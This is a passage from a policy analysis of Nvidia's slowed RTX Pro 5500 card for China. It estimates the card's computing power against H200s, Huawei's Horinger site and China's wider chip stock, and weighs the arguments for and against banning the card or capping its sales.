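| 8-bit operations per second, in quintillions (billion billions) | 36–54 | 300–450 | 600–900 |
| Memory bandwidth, million GB/s | 84 | 699 | 1,398 |
| Power for the cards alone | 36 MW | 300 MW | 600 MW |
| Power including servers | 47 MW | 390 MW | 780 MW |
| Power including servers and cooling | 59 MW | 490 MW | 980 MW |
| H200 equivalents by computing speed | 18,000–27,000 | 152,000–227,000 | 303,000–455,000 |
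| H200 equivalents by bandwidth | 17,000 | 146,000 | 291,000 |

A million cards running at full load all year would draw about 980 megawatts and use about 8.6 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than 0.1 percent of China's consumption. China has enough power, but buyers would still need enough data centres with large grid connections. H200s with the same total bandwidth would draw about 360 megawatts, including their servers.

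### Why the two conversions differ

An H200 can do about 410 operations at 8-bit precision for every byte it reads from memory, and a slowed RTX Pro 5500 can do about 430. Converting slowed cards into H200 equivalents therefore gives nearly the same result by computing speed as by memory bandwidth. A full-speed card could do about 640 operations per byte, so it counts for more by computing speed than by bandwidth.

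Memory bandwidth is the better measure of how fast the cards can write answers, and computing speed is the better measure of how fast they can process long prompts. Computing speed gives only an upper limit on their training performance, because the links between cards are slow.

The choice of number format can matter more than either. The RTX Pro 5500's 4-bit mode, which the H200 lacks, doubles the card's speed. If a model works well at 4 bits, a million RTX Pro 5500s could process prompts about as fast as 600,000 to 900,000 H200s.

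Most estimates of national computing power measure 8-bit speed in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an older Nvidia accelerator with the same computing speed as the H200 but slower memory, so the two chips count equally by this measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but cautions against relying on operations per second alone.

### How much does China already have?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful comparison because researchers have studied it closely. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings can support. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

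They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

Sixty thousand RTX Pro 5500s would have 22 to 34 percent of Horinger's computing speed, and a million would have about four to six times its speed. The ratios are similar for memory bandwidth. Each 910C reads its memory at about 3,200 GB/s, so 60,000 of the Nvidia cards would have a quarter of the total bandwidth of Horinger's 910Cs, and a million would have about four times as much.

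The cards would also use about as much electricity as Huawei's chips for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The RTX Pro 5500 would need 1.7 to 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including its share of the server's power.

There is no official figure for China's total computing power, but estimates give a rough scale. Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, and rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100. If a 910B is worth 0.3 to 0.4 of an H100, the chips sold equal about 900,000 H100s. The 600,000 910Cs that Huawei plans to make in 2026 would equal about 456,000 H100s.

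China also has many Nvidia chips that American rules were supposed to keep out. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts these at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, drawing 1.25 kilowatts each with their servers. It would be about 1.9 million if they were all Blackwell accelerators, which each do the work of 2.5 H100s and draw roughly 2 kilowatts.

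This estimate is less certain than the one for Horinger. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of these imports are ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 suggest many contain AI chips.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It published those figures in October, before the United States restricted such rentals.

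The table shows how the RTX Pro 5500s would compare with each of these, by computing speed.

| Existing or planned capacity | H100-equivalents | 60,000 cards | 500,000 cards | 1 million cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 22–34% | 190–280% | 370–560% |
| Huawei's planned 910C output in 2026 | 456,000 | 4–6% | 33–50% | 66–100% |
| Huawei 910B and 910C sales to March 2026 | About 900,000 | 2–3% | 17–25% | 34–51% |
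| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million | 2–3% | 15–23% | 30–45% |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1.2–1.9 million | 1–2% | 8–19% | 16–38% |

Huawei's past sales, the restricted Nvidia chips and the rented chips add up to 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents. The true total is probably higher, because this sum leaves out newer Huawei chips, other Chinese makers and the Nvidia chips that China bought legally. Buying 60,000 cards would add less than 1 percent to the sum, and buying a million would add 8 to 15 percent.

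### What would the cards do for users?

If each card ran its own copy of a 70-billion-parameter model and answered 16 people at once, it could generate at most about 400 tokens per second in total. At half that rate, to allow for inefficient software and periods of low demand, 60,000 cards would generate about 1 trillion tokens a day, enough for a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A million cards could generate about 17 billion such answers a day.

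Agents use far more tokens, so that capacity may not be enough for every internet user in China. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens to finish a programming task, 60,000 cards could handle about 10 million tasks a day. Many companies also want to serve larger models, which would lower all these figures.

The H200 conversions slightly overstate the RTX Pro 5500's capacity for this kind of work, because an H200 can serve more people at once. With both chips fully loaded, a million RTX Pro 5500s would generate about as much text as 225,000 H200s.

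Even so, half a million cards would noticeably ease the shortage for a company such as ByteDance, which could then offer longer answers, looser usage limits or lower prices. The first 60,000, divided among several buyers, would mostly help companies with modest needs.

### Could they train a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training a leading American frontier model in 2026 might take 10^27 operations, about 300 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. If each card sustained 140 trillion operations per second, 60,000 cards would need almost four years to complete that training, and a million would need less than three months.

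The second figure is unrealistic because the cards' links are too slow for a run of that size. No company is likely to get a million cards soon either, let alone use them all for one job.

The cards could still help Chinese developers train better models indirectly. A company that moved its chatbots onto RTX Pro 5500s could free its H200s or better Huawei chips for training. Developers also train models by having them attempt many programming or mathematics problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, which the cards do reasonably well, and developers can run it on many small groups of cards.

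This makes it hard to treat an inference card as harmless to America's lead. The cards would help frontier training less than the equivalent number of H200s would, but the effect would grow with the number of cards.

### The case against selling

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in a policy statement on 27 July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The statement predates the RTX Pro 5500, and it is unclear whether Amodei would consider the card powerful.

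The consultancy Rhodium Group explains the reasoning behind this position in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Anthropic and its allies think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could give whoever does so first a decisive lead. They want the United States to use its advantage in computing power before that happens. They also argue that the United States can slow down for safety only if China does too.

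The best evidence for this side is how far behind China is in making chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. American chips could therefore add a lot to the computing power China can produce itself.

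The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. It also claimed that Huawei would produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That claim is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's ratio, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Nvidia is far ahead by both estimates.

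Another think tank, the Institute for Progress, made an argument about inference that is more relevant to this card. It found that H200s nearly match Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators for many inference jobs, which suggests that a chip well behind the newest ones can still be very useful. But the comparison supports the critics less well for the RTX Pro 5500, which has less than a third of the H200's bandwidth.

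The critics' argument is weak if early deliveries are as small as expected. In Rhodium's scenarios, American computing power in 2027 is six or seven times what Chinese companies can use. If the ratio is six, 60,000 cards would barely change it, while a million would lower it to between 5.2 and 5.6.

The cards would matter more if Washington enforced its other controls strictly. Rhodium estimates that cracking down on smuggling and remote access and withdrawing H200 licences would raise the ratio to 12 in 2027. Chinese companies would then start with about half as much computing power, and a million RTX Pro 5500s would cut the ratio to 9 or 10.

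Members of Congress often argue instead that China's military could use American chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this argument at a hearing on 3 December, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Raja Krishnamurthy, a Democratic congressman, made a similar point in EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026).

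This concern remains even if Nvidia delivers few cards, because a military unit could run a capable model on a few dozen. But China already has far more chips than that, so blocking this card would not stop its military from running such models. It might only make larger projects slower or more expensive.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive by early December, told House committees on 1 December that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected market in China, where it could grow, improve its technology and set standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," Huang said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

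Huang was defending licensed sales in general, but his argument suits the RTX Pro 5500 because customers would use it mainly for inference, the work for which Chinese chips can most easily replace Nvidia's. American restrictions are already pushing large buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and DeepSeek serves a popular model on Huawei's chips.

Rhodium's modelling partly supports the argument made by Nvidia's supporters. Under strict controls, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese companies by 2030 if China struggles to expand chip production, but only five times as much if it succeeds. Under a looser approach that lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers, the ratios would be five and three, respectively. If strict controls caused China's chipmakers to succeed when they would otherwise have struggled, the ratio would be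 five under either approach.

The Institute for Progress thinks exports would do little to slow China's move to domestic chips. Beijing has funded that effort through periods of both strict and loose American controls. Higher demand for Chinese chips would not remove the limits on China's manufacturing and memory either.

Beijing's own restrictions have also done much to limit China's access to Nvidia chips. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s covered by its American licences. It took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year. The H200s stored in Hong Kong in November had roughly twice the total bandwidth of a million RTX Pro 5500s.

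Selling 60,000 cards would do very little for Nvidia's position in China, because Chinese engineers already use Nvidia's software on far more chips than that. Selling a million would do more to keep them using it.

If Nvidia's cards met some of the demand in China, Huawei could ease its limits on foreign sales, which would weaken Huang's argument about standards.

Supporters also argue that China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage. That leverage is limited because cards already sold would keep working after the United States banned further sales. Washington could threaten to cut off future deliveries and software support, but Chinese companies know this and have a reason to prepare.

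### Would a limit on numbers make more sense than a ban?

Banning the card to stop the first 60,000 deliveries would achieve little. It would keep less than 1 percent of existing computing power from Chinese companies and give them another reason to distrust American suppliers. Nvidia would also lose little money.

The case for intervening is much stronger if deliveries reach a million cards a year. At that rate, Nvidia would supply China with at least two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei planned to get from the 910C in 2026. Chinese buyers have ordered more than ten million, equal to at least three million H200s by computing speed. If Nvidia filled all the orders, even over several years, the Council on Foreign Relations' warning about H200s would apply to this card too.

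American rules limit how powerful each card can be but apparently not how many Nvidia can sell to ordinary Chinese buyers. Washington could set an annual limit, as it did for the H200, and let early deliveries go ahead. That would require a licence or reporting system, and officials would have to watch for buyers who split their orders among distributors.

A limit would also only partly address Nvidia's complaint, because its customers could not be sure of getting enough cards to plan large data centres around them. But limited supply already makes such plans difficult, so Nvidia might lose few sales in 2027 under a limit of several hundred thousand cards.

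Congress may prefer a simpler policy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. The RTX Pro 5500 is not one of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, so lawmakers who accept Moolenaar's standard could still disagree about whether to allow its sale.
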